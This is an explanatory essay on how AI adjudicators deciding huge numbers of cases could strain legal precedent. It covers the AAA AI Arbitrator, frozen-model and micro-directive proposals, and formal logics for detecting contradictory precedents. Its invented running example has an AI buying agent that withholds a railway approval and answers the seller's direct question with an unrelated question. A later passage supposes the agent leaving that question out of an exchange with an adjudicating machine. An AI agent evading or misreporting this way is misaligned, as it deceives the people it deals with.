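# Keeping precedent coherent when AI adjudicators decide millions of cases

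## What is precedent, and why would AI adjudicators strain it?

A precedent is a decided case that later decision-makers must, or may, follow. In England, the United States, India and the other countries whose legal systems descend from English common law, much of the law of contract, accident and property comes from such cases, so lawyers have to read them to know the rules. Stare decisis (Latin for "to stand by things decided") is the doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions, even when the judges in the new case would otherwise have chosen differently. The usual defence is that this treats people in the same position alike and lets them predict how a dispute would go before they sign anything. It also saves judges from arguing every question afresh.

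Those benefits depend on someone being able to read the decisions. An AI adjudicator, meaning an AI system that decides a dispute or drafts a decision that a human normally adopts, could write decisions far faster than people can read them. If each decision constrained the next, rulings might contradict one another without anyone noticing, or the rules might change too often for anyone to rely on them. This is a design problem for a system that does not yet exist, so the evidence is indirect. Some comes from human courts, some from formal models of reasoning with cases, and some from tests of AI models on legal questions, while much of the rest is inference.

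### A fact the buyer kept quiet

The example throughout is an invented dispute. An AI agent is buying a plot of land on its owner's behalf. The agent knows that the town has approved a railway station nearby, which will raise the plot's price, but does not tell the seller. After the sale, the seller learns about the station and complains, and an adjudicator must decide whether the agent's silence was wrongful.

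Two facts favour the seller. It asked directly whether the buyer knew of anything affecting the value (the buyer's agent replied with a question about the closing date), and the station was important to the price. Two other facts favour the buyer. The approval was public, recorded in the town's minutes, and the seller had its own AI agent that could have checked them. A legally relevant fact that favours one side is called a factor.

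Courts have already faced a human version of this problem. In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1817, a tobacco buyer in New Orleans learned early that the War of 1812 was over, which meant higher prices. The seller asked if there was any news, and the buyer stayed silent. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a buyer need not volunteer outside information that both sides could equally well obtain, but added that neither side may say or do anything to impose on the other. The Court sent the case back for a new trial. Lawyers have had room to argue for two centuries about whether those two statements allow a buyer to stay silent when asked directly.

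The National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes software agents that increasingly buy services, commit funds and accept terms without a person reviewing the deal as it happens. It also describes an open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, which ties a cryptographic fingerprint of the contract terms to the payment so that both sides can later prove what the terms were. That would help in a dispute over the price or the delivery date. It would not help the seller of the plot much, because nobody disputes the terms in that case, only what the agent owed the seller before there were any.

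### How a decided case binds

Suppose the first adjudicator to hear the dispute rules for the seller, giving the reason that a buyer must answer a direct question about an important fact. That reason is the ratio (short for *ratio decidendi*), the reason or rule on which the decision rests and the part that binds. If she remarks in passing that she would have ruled the same way had the seller never asked, that remark is an *obiter dictum*, which later adjudicators may follow or ignore.

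In practice the line is hard to draw, because judges seldom mark the ratio in their opinions. One reader will take the ratio here to be "buyers must answer direct questions". Another will say it covers only important facts. A third will notice that the town's minutes were tedious to search and conclude that the ruling covers only facts that are nominally public. All three readings fit the outcome, but they settle different numbers of future cases. Much of the argument in a common-law court is about how broadly to read an old ratio, and the later court has considerable influence over the answer.

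Which courts a ratio binds depends on the deciding court's place in the hierarchy. Under vertical binding, trial courts must follow the appeal courts above them. Horizontal binding is a court's duty to follow its own earlier decisions, and it varies widely between legal systems. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated its past decisions as strictly binding from 1898 until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them where that seemed right. In the US federal appeal courts, a three-judge panel must normally follow the decisions of earlier panels of the same court until the full court or the Supreme Court changes them. Federal trial judges do not bind each other, even in the same courthouse. A high-volume system would presumably have nearly all its AI adjudicators at the lowest level, so whether they bind one another matters far more there than it does for human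 trial judges.

A later adjudicator who does not want to follow a binding case has two main options. One is to distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. If the next seller never asked about the value of the land, an adjudicator can say that the first ruling was about direct questions and decide for the buyer. The difference has to bear on the reason for the first ruling, so it would not be enough that the plot was in a different town. The earlier case remains a precedent, but it applies slightly less widely than before. A court can keep distinguishing a precedent until it governs little beyond its own facts.

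Overruling is blunter because a court with the authority to do so declares that an earlier precedent is no longer law. In common-law courts, the new rule usually applies to the dispute that prompted it, even though the parties may have relied on the old rule. This is a large part of why judges require more than disagreement with a precedent before they overrule it.

In civil-law countries, which include France, Germany, Japan and most of Latin America, courts start from a code enacted by the legislature, and past cases officially carry less weight. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when deciding cases, so in principle a judgment settles matters only between its parties. But French lower courts pay close attention to the high courts, and French lawyers give particular weight to *jurisprudence constante*, a settled line of consistent decisions. In Germany,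 a statute makes the decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court binding on other courts. Civil-law and common-law countries therefore differ in how much weight they give precedent, not in whether they use it. An English barrister may win by citing a single case from the right court, while a French lawyer would want an article of the code and a series of judgments applying it.

That difference might matter for AI adjudicators, whose volume of decisions neither tradition was designed to handle. A system that waits for a settled line of decisions can disregard one stray ruling, which looks like an advantage when rulings are plentiful. But among many millions of decisions, an advocate's software could find something resembling a settled line for almost any proposition if it searched hard enough.

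### Contradiction, churn and sheer growth

A body of precedent can go wrong in three ways, which are worth distinguishing because fixing one can make another worse.

Contradiction is the most familiar. Two precedents contradict each other when they require opposite outcomes, or when they rank the same opposing reasons in opposite ways. Suppose one adjudicator rules for the seller on the four facts above, and the next day another rules for the buyer on the same facts. The owner of a third buying agent cannot comply with both rulings, and the result of the next dispute will depend on which ruling the adjudicator happens to find. Contradictions over ranking are harder to spot, because two cases may look quite different even though a direct question outweighs public availability in one and not in the other. Stating this precisely requires a formal definition, which comes later.

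Churn means change in the operative rules so frequent that people cannot rely on them. It can occur even when the law is consistent on any given day. Suppose the rule in March is that buyers must answer direct questions. In April a senior tier of adjudicators overrules it for facts on the public record, and in June it reverses that decision. An owner who sets up a buying agent in March cannot know which rule will govern a sale in summer. Churn is seldom a serious problem in human appeal courts because cases take months or years to reach them. That delay limits how often the rules change, though nobody designed it to. AI adjudicators that hear an appeal in an afternoon would have no such limit unless someone built one.

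Precedent can also grow beyond what anyone can read. The rules may then be both consistent and stable, but no person knows what they are. The answer to the seller's complaint exists somewhere among forty million decisions, perhaps as an exception to an exception, and the seller could not have found it before the sale. Search software would help with that, but it would help less with oversight, because a legislator or senior judge who might object to a rule must first learn that it exists.

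Growth, contradiction and churn interact. Contradictions go unnoticed in decisions nobody reads. Each contradiction someone finds calls for overruling one of the two cases, and many overrulings amount to churn. Adjudicators can avoid overruling by drawing finer distinctions, but this adds cases and exceptions, which is more growth. Evaluating a remedy therefore means checking its effects on all three.

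### How much reading would it take?

If AI adjudicators issued one million decisions a day, each 2,000 words long, they would produce 2 billion words a day. The number of decisions and their length are assumptions for illustration, not measurements or forecasts.

A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, or 60 decisions of 2,000 words each. At that rate, reading a million decisions a day would take about 16,700 full-time readers. They could read each decision once, with no time for breaks, notes or checking whether it is consistent with one a colleague read last week. To notice a contradiction, a reader has to know both decisions, and with 16,700 readers the chance that the same person reads both is tiny.

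Even at a hundredth of that volume, or ten thousand decisions a day, reading every decision would occupy about 167 people full time. Shorter decisions would help, but a decision with very thin reasons makes a poor precedent because it contains little ratio to follow. So at anything near these volumes, people could sample the decisions but not read them all, and whatever keeps the decisions coherent would have to work mostly without people.

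### What AI adjudicators do today

Actual practice is far from this. The legal scholar Datzov writes that numerous courts around the world have begun to adopt automated adjudicators, and in *AI Jurisprudence* (2024) sorts such systems into AI-Assisted, AI-Led and AI-Automated judges, according to how much of the judge's work they take over. Online marketplaces and payment companies also use software to help decide large numbers of buyers' complaints, but they usually don't publish their reasons, and later complainants cannot cite the outcomes. The best-documented case of a machine drafting reasoned decisions is a private one in the United States.

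The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit body that administers arbitration, in which parties agree to have a private arbitrator instead of a court settle their dispute with a binding decision called an award. On 3 November 2025, it opened a tool called the AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes without live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

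Both sides have to opt in to the tool; if the respondent declines, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitration. The claimant uploads its exhibits and legal authorities, and the AI writes descriptions of them, which the claimant can edit. The respondent then does the same. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that there is no hearing, that written exchanges run on ten-business-day cycles, and that the AI selects the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the parties can object to that person after checking a list of possible conflicts of interest, which the system also generates.

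Next the AI summarizes the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on the summary. The human arbitrator reads both and confirms the structure for the legal analysis. The AI writes that analysis and the arbitrator gives feedback. The AI then drafts a proposed award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They therefore cannot tell how much of the final text the arbitrator changed.

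Whether this tool is an AI adjudicator in the sense used here depends on how often arbitrators adopt its draft more or less as it stands. The American Arbitration Association says on its page that the tool does not decide cases and that a human always does. Yet under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", and its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" it. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, cites research on automation bias, the tendency of people who review a machine's recommendation to accept it even when it is wrong, and worries that arbitrators will gradually start approving drafts instead of deciding cases. That worry seems reasonable, but testing it would require a run of completed cases.

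There may not be many. *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that the tool had not issued its first award as of March, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The association has since widened the tool's scope. By December 2026 its page covered two-party, documents-only commercial cases as well as construction ones, and named 17 arbitrators on the panel. A dispute like the one over the railway station could in principle now qualify if both owners agreed, with the two agents' message logs as the documents.

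The performance figures deserve some caution too. In October 2025, before the launch, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, from "early testing". The current page gives the same numbers as early results. The association told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. No award had been issued by March, so none of these figures can have come from a body of finished cases when they first appeared.

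By most accounts, the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, but two of the practitioners in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) say the material was the files of about 1,400 documents-only matters from a two-year period. The second figure works out to about two cases a day, and a million decisions a day is around half a million times that rate. At 2,000 words a case, the imaginary reader from the last section would finish all 1,400 in 23 working days. Human sign-off would become impractical long before the volume reached a million a day, because the 17 panel members together could read only about a thousand drafts a day, even if they decided nothing.

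Legislatures may not let it go that far. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes a California statute, in force from 1 January 2027, that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. It also reports that a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had given an AI his authority to decide. It is unclear whether the AAA's combination of consent and human review satisfies rules like these. It is also unclear how far such rules can reach. David Horton, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, thinks a categorical state ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that makes arbitration agreements enforceable.

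Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, present Arbitrus.ai, an automated arbitration service with a flat fee of $10,000. They predict an "Arbitration State" in which machines decide private disputes in large numbers and draw cases away from the public courts, and they write of billions of private trials. Their evidence is a test on 100 hypothetical scenarios, in which they report no hallucinations and two ungrounded sources. Two of the three authors are officers of the company that sells the product, and the paper's title openly promotes it. The paper is better evidence that some people want mass machine adjudication than that it works.

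Arbitration at such volumes would not by itself create precedent. An arbitral award binds the parties to it and seldom anyone else. Many awards are confidential, so later arbitrators could not follow them. No appeal court makes awards consistent with one another. US courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and according to Horton they generally cannot examine the reasoning. Two arbitrators could reach opposite results on the station and the town's minutes, and both awards would stand. Binding precedent made by machines, at a scale that people cannot read, therefore does not yet exist. A legislature, a court system or a large private institution would have to decide deliberately to give the rulings that force.

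Past awards already influence new ones in the AAA's system by a different route, because the system learned from them. Omer Er, another of the practitioners in Er and colleagues, warns that a model trained on old awards takes on the biases and prevailing tendencies of the people who wrote them. A losing party can argue that a precedent is distinguishable or ask a higher court to overrule it, but the party has no comparable way to answer an old award whose only influence is on how a model drafts.

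## Would AI adjudicators need precedent at all?

If the problem is too many binding decisions, the simplest solution would be to make none of them binding. Lawyers usually give five reasons for following earlier cases, but some depend on human judges being slow, expensive and different from one another, and AI adjudicators might be none of these.

### Five reasons to follow an old case

Equal treatment is probably the most familiar reason to follow precedent. If one seller wins because the buyer dodged a direct question, the next seller in that position should win too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that it is unclear why the similarity of two cases is a reason to decide them the same way. If the first decision was wrong, repeating it wrongs a second person without helping the first. Equal treatment is therefore a better argument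 for precedent where the law leaves two acceptable answers and what matters most is that everyone gets the same one. Using copies of one model as adjudicators helps with this, because the copies do not differ in temperament the way human judges do.

Even when adjudicators are fast and can be copied, people still rely on predictable rulings to plan. Owners need to know the rule before their agents buy anything, and one instruction may now govern thousands of purchases before the first dispute is resolved. However, precedent is only one way to make rulings predictable. If an owner could ask the adjudicator in advance and get the same answer it would give later, old cases would add little predictability.

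Saving effort is the weakest of the five reasons for AI adjudicators to follow precedent. A model can work out the law of disclosure from scratch in seconds, and finding the relevant decisions among forty million might take more computing than starting from the statute.

Precedent also restrains the decision-maker, because a judge who bends the law for a friend makes a rule that strangers can later use. An AI model has no friends to favor, but the company that trains it and the institution that writes its instructions have interests of their own. They can also change every copy at once, which nobody could do with a thousand human judges. Binding decisions that anyone can read would make a sudden change visible and give the losing side grounds to object. This justification for precedent is therefore stronger when the adjudicators are copies of one model, although the people who need restraining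 are now those who control it.

Finally, past decisions store information. After several hundred disputes like the one over the railway station, adjudicators might have learned that sellers' agents rarely find approvals buried in a town's minutes. Agreement among many judges with different experience is also some evidence that their answer is right. A million matching rulings by copies of one model are much weaker evidence, because the copies share the same mistakes. The facts in those cases would still be useful, but an adjudicator can learn from them without having to follow the outcomes.

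### The case for deciding every dispute afresh

A defender of AI adjudication could argue that a model provides the remaining three benefits of precedent (equal treatment, reliance and restraint) without needing precedent. Suppose a state adopts a single model, freezes its weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), removes any randomness, and has it apply the statute directly to each dispute. The same case file would always produce the same result. Anyone could run a planned deal through the model before signing, and nobody could use pressure to change how it decides from one case to the next.

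Precedent would also have drawbacks in such a system. A binding precedent changes the outcome only when the adjudicator would otherwise have decided differently, so it matters only when it leads to a decision that is mistaken in the adjudicator's own judgment. Human courts accept this to get consistency from judges who disagree, but a system that uses one frozen model has no such disagreement to resolve. Precedent also makes the rules depend on the order in which disputes arrive, since the first one may set the rule even if the lawyers argued it badly. And a system with no case base (the set of decided cases that constrains a new decision) cannot accumulate contradictory precedents or more precedents than people can read.

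Kieffaber (2024), who co-wrote the paper promoting Arbitrus.ai, claims in *Predictability, AI, And Judicial Futurism* that everyone is either a moralist or a formalist. In his view, a moralist needs a complete account of the objective good, while a formalist should welcome a machine that applies the law as written. He rejects the middle position that many lawyers think they hold. The argument for a frozen model doesn't need a claim that strong, but it does need the written law to settle most disputes.

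In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predict a new form of law, the micro-directive, that would settle what the law requires before anyone acts. Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is precise in advance ("disclose any public works approved within two kilometres"), from standards, whose content becomes clear only when someone applies them ("deal fairly"). Rules are easy to follow but fit some cases badly, while standards fit better but leave people unsure what they require. They expect micro-directives to combine the benefits of both without the drawbacks. Lawmakers would set complex goals, and machines would translate them into what Casey and Niblett describe as a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible scenarios. Before replying to the seller's question, the buying agent might receive the command "tell this seller about the station", and if it obeyed,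 there would be no dispute to adjudicate.

Something like this already exists on a small scale. An American taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the Internal Revenue Service and receive a private letter ruling on how tax law applies to it. The taxpayer can normally rely on the ruling if the description was accurate, but other taxpayers cannot cite it as precedent. Advance answers for one person can therefore work without binding anyone else, but the officials who give them have to apply published statutes, regulations and court decisions.

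Easier prediction might also favour case law. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* starts from much the same premise as Casey and Niblett but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that common law and standards can evolve as courts meet new facts, and that their main drawback is that people find it hard to predict how courts will apply them. Better legal search and prediction reduce that drawback, so more computing power should encourage law built from cases. Both forecasts are theoretical, and they differ mainly over whether lawmakers can say in advance what they want in situations nobody has met yet.

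### What a frozen model would leave unsettled

An adjudicator can give the same result whenever it sees the same file and still fail to treat like cases alike. One that ruled for the seller whenever the plot number was even would be perfectly repeatable, but it would decide similar disputes differently because of an irrelevant detail. No two real disputes have identical files, so someone has to say which differences matter. Courts do this publicly through a precedent's ratio, the legal reasoning on which the decision rests. Without a ratio, outsiders could only compare outcomes and guess which differences had mattered.

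The model would also not stay the same for long. Developers retire old models, legislatures pass new statutes, and successive versions of a model do not always decide the same dispute the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that an old model and its replacement agree on 98 disputes in 100. At a million decisions a day, 20,000 people who would have won under the old model would lose each day, even though no legislature or court had changed the law.

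An adjudicator must also apply the version of the law that was in force when the events happened, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out. If the law on disclosure is partly whatever the model would have answered in March, then an institution deciding a dispute in the autumn about a March sale has to keep the March model running. The institution could instead require each new model to reproduce the old one's results on a large set of decided cases before it is used. That seems sensible, but decided cases would then constrain later ones, as precedent does, and engineers would choose which cases counted.

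The institution could keep the same model indefinitely, but the law might then stop developing. Crootof, in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), argues that translating rules into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence. She thinks this could make the common law, which is already slow to change, stagnate. Human judges read the news, grow older and retire, and the law shifts as they do. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, similarly worries that AI adjudication would weaken the law's role in helping people notice moral features of a situation that they had missed. A system of precedent can at least change openly, because adjudicators can distinguish or overrule earlier decisions.

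A single model is also unlikely in private dispute resolution. Two arbitration providers might use models from different companies to apply the same contract law. If one model tends to favour buyers who kept quiet and the other sellers who asked, buyers and sellers will each try to get their preferred provider into the contract, and nothing will reconcile the two lines of decisions. A state could license only one model, but that would give its supplier a lot of influence over what contracts mean. An advantage of written precedent is that any company's model can follow it.

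Better models would not remove the difficulty with open-ended standards. Suppose the statute says only that a buyer must "deal fairly". Linna and Linna list general clauses of this kind, such as "reasonableness", among the hard problems for AI, and note that a judge may not refuse to decide because the law is unclear. They conclude that existing techniques for improving AI systems solve some narrow problems but not those that require discretion. That assessment may date quickly, but a more capable model would still face a choice about the railway station. Making buyers answer direct questions protects sellers but also reduces buyers' reward for finding out about stations. If the legislature has not said how to weigh those effects, a micro-directive must still contain someone's answer. A precedent gives the answer once, with a date and a reason that a higher tier or the legislature can reject.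 A frozen model's answer came from training, and probably nobody could say when it was chosen or why.

### Reasons a losing party can contest

If the seller loses, they may ask why. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato comparing a doctor who only treats the patient with one who also persuades him. Plato's speaker thinks the second is much better. The corresponding question for AI adjudicators is whether they owe the loser a reason as well as a correct decision.

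In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Volokh argues that persuasive output would be enough. In a passage quoted by Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he asks the AI judge only to give reasons that support its decision, and carefully avoids asking it to explain how it reached that decision.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this leaves out something essential. He imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns of words in existing texts and predicts, word for word, the opinion a human judge would have written. Suppose it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain patterns of letters occur with certain frequencies in certain documents. That explains the output, but it gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI judge working from statistical correlations has the same problem,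 however accurate it becomes, because its decision does not rest on the reasons printed in its opinion. Even a human judge who mechanically applies a rule passes his test, since "there is a rule that says so" is at least the right kind of answer.

Much depends on whether a model's stated reason can help produce its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that it cannot, because he treats every AI system of the relevant kind as a predictor of what humans would regard as correct. That assumption may not hold for models that write out an argument before giving a decision, since the written steps may affect the decision. Researchers could test this by altering a step and checking whether the decision changes.

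If he is right, AI decisions have no ratio in the strict sense. Making their stated reasons binding would still supply part of what is missing. Once the seller's win is a precedent, the sentence "a buyer must answer a direct question about an important fact" governs the next dispute, whatever process generated it. The next losing party can argue that the adjudicator misread the sentence, or that it should not cover facts in public minutes. If the sentence were not binding, the institution could ignore it the next day. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would probably call this justification after the fact, which he rejects because he thinks the process itself must be defensible in advance. That objection seems strong for the first person who loses under a new reason, but weaker for later parties, who could have read the rule beforehand.

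He concedes that jury verdicts are a powerful counterexample, because juries give no reasons. But a verdict binds only the parties, and later courts do not treat it as precedent. Legal systems seem more willing to accept an unexplained decision when nobody else has to follow it.

Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), worry more about what people will come to expect of courts than about any single decision. They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which favours standardisation. AI adjudication makes codified justice cheap and gives it at least an appearance of impartiality, so they expect people to value it more and to demand more automation. They also fear that the legal system will become harder to understand, more dependent on data, and more alienating and disillusioning. A review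 of their article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, compares this to video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but on penalties and ejections it only advises the referee, who makes the final decision.

The seller who says "my case is different" is asking for equitable justice. A model deciding each dispute afresh could accept that argument, but doing so would help nobody else. Under precedent, a successful argument becomes an exception that the next seller can cite. Precedent cannot stop the shift that Re and Solow-Niederman predict, and rigid precedent might speed it up, but it does let individual judgments become part of the general rules.

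### Does the law have to be readable?

A micro-directive might specify exactly what a person must do while the law itself remains unpublished. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, including keeping the rules secret, making them impossible to understand, making them contradict each other, and changing them too often.

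Fuller wanted the law published even though he did not expect most people to read it. One reason was that the few who do read it influence how others behave. Publication also lets the public criticise the rules and check whether officials follow them.

Law that people could learn only by asking a machine would meet part of this demand, perhaps better than existing law does. Few sellers of land have read *Laidlaw v. Organ*, and a short answer is more useful than the full case law to someone facing a single decision. Endicott and Yeung oppose replacing general rules with micro-directives, but in *The Death of Law?* (2021) they accept that a "legal satnav" on a phone could tell people their legal position with unprecedented clarity.

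The public would find it harder to criticize the law, though, because a newspaper cannot print a rule that exists only as separate answers to separate people. Researchers could help by sending the machine thousands of invented disputes and publishing the pattern, but they would be inferring the rule from its answers. Checking officials would be even harder, because if the law is whatever the machine answers, nobody can show that an answer departed from the law. Endicott and Yeung argue that officials who apply a general rule can point to it as a reason separate from their own say-so, even though every general rule fits some cases badly. In their view, a state that merely orders people to obey the machine has given up much of its responsibility for what the law requires. They call the result technological management and deny that it is law.

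Now suppose the buyer gets one answer from its machine, that silence is permitted, and the seller gets another, that the buyer must disclose. Two lawyers can also disagree, but they can argue over a text that both have read. Without such a text, each owner has only a prediction of what some adjudicator will do, and neither can show that the other's is mistaken. The buyer cannot know before the sale whether it must disclose. If it later loses the case, it cannot show that it followed the law as it stood, because its only evidence is one machine's answer, which conflicts with another's.

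Making one machine official and its answers binding would protect the buyer who asks, but the seller could lose its claim because of an exchange it took no part in and never saw. The buyer's agent might have left the seller's direct question out of that exchange. Publishing the answers, with the facts and a reason for each, and requiring the machine to follow them in later cases would remove much of that unfairness, but it would also make the answers precedents.

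Publication alone would not meet Fuller's requirement that law be understandable either, because forty million published answers are no easier to understand than forty million judgments. But the surviving arguments for precedent apply mainly where a decision settles something the statute left open, so they do not require every answer to bind. Most of a million daily disputes would presumably raise nothing new. The smaller number of binding decisions would still have to be consistent with one another.

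## When do two precedents contradict each other?

Keeping binding decisions consistent requires a test for contradiction that software can apply. Researchers in AI and law, the field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have worked on one for decades. Most of their models reduce a case to its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. The best-known list comes from CATO, a program that taught law students to argue about trade secrets, and has 13 factors for each side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26. For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee, and the defendant if the plaintiff took no security measures.

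Letters can stand for the four factors in the dispute over the railway station:

- a: the seller asked directly (favours the seller)
- b: the fact was important (favours the seller)
- d: the fact was public (favours the buyer)
- e: the seller had its own agent (favours the buyer)

A set such as {a, b, d} then describes one dispute, and Γ stands for the case base, the set of cases already decided.

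### Winning again on a stronger case

The result model, the simpler of the two main models, ignores the adjudicator's reasons. It requires that a side that won one dispute also win any later dispute that is at least as strong for it. A new dispute is at least as strong for the seller if it has every factor favouring the seller that the old one had, and no factor favouring the buyer that the old one lacked. If X is the old dispute, Y is the new one, and X(seller) means the factors in X that favour the seller, the test is X(seller) ⊆ Y(seller) and Y(buyer) ⊆ X(buyer), where ⊆ means "is contained in". Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning.

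If a seller wins on {a, b, d}, another seller must win on {a, b}, where the fact was not public and the buyer therefore has one factor fewer. But an adjudicator can still decide either way on {a, b, d, e}, where the buyer has an extra factor, and on {a, d}, where the seller has one fewer.

In this model, a case base is inconsistent if one case breaks the constraint set by another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade-secret law, and the same pattern is easy to construct for sellers of land. Suppose factors a and b favour the seller, while d and e count against the seller. One seller wins on {a, d, e}, and another loses on {a, b, d} despite having a stronger case. A third seller with {a, d} must then win, because the first seller won with more against them, but must also lose, because the second lost with more in their favour.

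### What the winning reason outranks

The second model, the reason model, also takes account of the ratio. Horty (2025) sets it out at book length in *The Logic of Precedent*. The idea goes back to Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), which argues that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty's earlier paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as building up a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, with no single court in charge.

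A case in this model has three parts, (X, R, s). X is the set of factors, s is the side that won, and R is the reason, a set of factors from X that all favour s. An adjudicator who decides for s because of R has judged R stronger than any reason for the losing side contained in X. The decision ranks a losing-side reason U below a winning-side reason V, written U < V, whenever X contains all of U and V contains all of R. V can be larger than R because extra factors on the winning side only make the reason stronger. A case base is inconsistent if one of its cases ranks a reason U below a reason V and another ranks V below U.

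Now suppose that two smaller disputes reached adjudicators before the one over the station:

- Case 1 has the factors {a, b, d}. A seller with no agent asked directly about an important fact, which was public. The adjudicator decided for the seller because of a.
- Case 2 has the factors {a, d, e}. A seller with an agent asked directly about a minor fact, which was also public. The adjudicator decided for the buyer because of d.

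In Case 1 the only factor on the losing side was d, so the decision ranks {d} < {a}. In Case 2 the only factor on the losing side was a, so the decision ranks {a} < {d}. One adjudicator held that a direct question outweighs public availability, and the other held the reverse.

The two decisions are consistent under the result model and contradict each other only in their reasons. The seller's position was weaker in Case 2 because the fact was minor and the seller had an agent, so the adjudicator was free to decide for the buyer.

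*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that is easier to picture. The test removes from each case any winning-side factor that the adjudicator did not rely on. Case 1 loses b and becomes {a, d}, won by the seller. Case 2 loses e and becomes {a, d}, won by the buyer. The stripped cases are identical but have opposite winners, so the two precedents contradict each other. The paper proves that a case base is consistent exactly when one decision-maker could have produced all the stripped cases without ever turning against a side because its position had improved. Rulings by thousands of AI adjudicators can be checked in the same way.

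Whether two precedents contradict each other can therefore depend on how the reason is worded. If the adjudicator in Case 1 had relied on a and b together, the pair would be consistent, because nobody in Case 2 weighed d against a direct question about an important fact. Mullins (2026) points out in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* that a longer reason constrains less, since fewer later disputes will contain all of it. Four factors allow 16 possible disputes. Taken alone, Case 1 settles four of them if its reason is a, but only two if its reason is a and b. If every adjudicator cited every factor on the winning side, the reason model would require no more than the result model does.

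An AI adjudicator that learned to write long, cautious reasons would produce few contradictions but also settle very little. A low count of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that the law is coherent unless we also know how many future disputes the reasons cover.

Later adjudicators can get the same effect by rereading Case 1 as if it had depended on b. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. In his example, a court holds that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry an assistance dog, and a later court rereads the ruling as covering only assistance dogs on a leash or in a cage. He shows that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, because they can confine any case to its own facts. He would treat the practice as a constrained form of overruling rather than as distinguishing. That seems the safer view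 for AI adjudicators, because software could reread thousands of precedents until no contradictions were left. Every old outcome would stand, but earlier adjudicators' reasons would no longer bind anyone.

### Living with an inconsistent case base

Horty's original test permits a new decision only if the case base is consistent after the decision is added. The test assumes that the case base was consistent beforehand, but Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) note in *When Precedents Clash* that real ones may not be. Once Cases 1 and 2 are both in the case base, no further decision can pass the test, because adding a case never removes a contradiction. A single contradictory decision among forty million would make every later ruling impermissible, including rulings that have nothing to do with silent buyers.

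Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, works out a weaker rule that Horty had suggested but not explored. Under this rule, a new decision must not add any inconsistency to the case base Γ. If inc(Γ) is the set of contradictory pairs of reasons in Γ, an adjudicator may add a case c as long as inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ). When Γ is consistent, the rule is equivalent to Horty's original test.

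The station dispute now has all four factors, {a, b, d, e}. Suppose the adjudicator wants to decide for the buyer because of d alone. That decision would rank every seller's reason in the dispute below d, including a and b together, which gives {a, b} < {d}. But Case 1 already ranks {d} < {a, b}. This clash is new because Case 2, which ranked a below d, did not contain b, so nobody had yet held that public availability outweighs a direct question about an important fact. Canavotto's rule therefore bars the decision.

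Deciding for the buyer because of d and e together gives {a, b} < {d, e}. This would create a contradiction only if {d, e} already ranked below a reason for the seller in some earlier case. The seller won only Case 1, which did not include e, the factor concerning the seller's own agent. No such ranking therefore exists, and the rule allows the decision.

By the same reasoning, the seller can win because of a and b together, but not because of a alone. Either side can still win here, because the contradiction between Cases 1 and 2 limits only the reasons that can justify the outcome. How much the contradiction matters depends on the facts, as the table shows.

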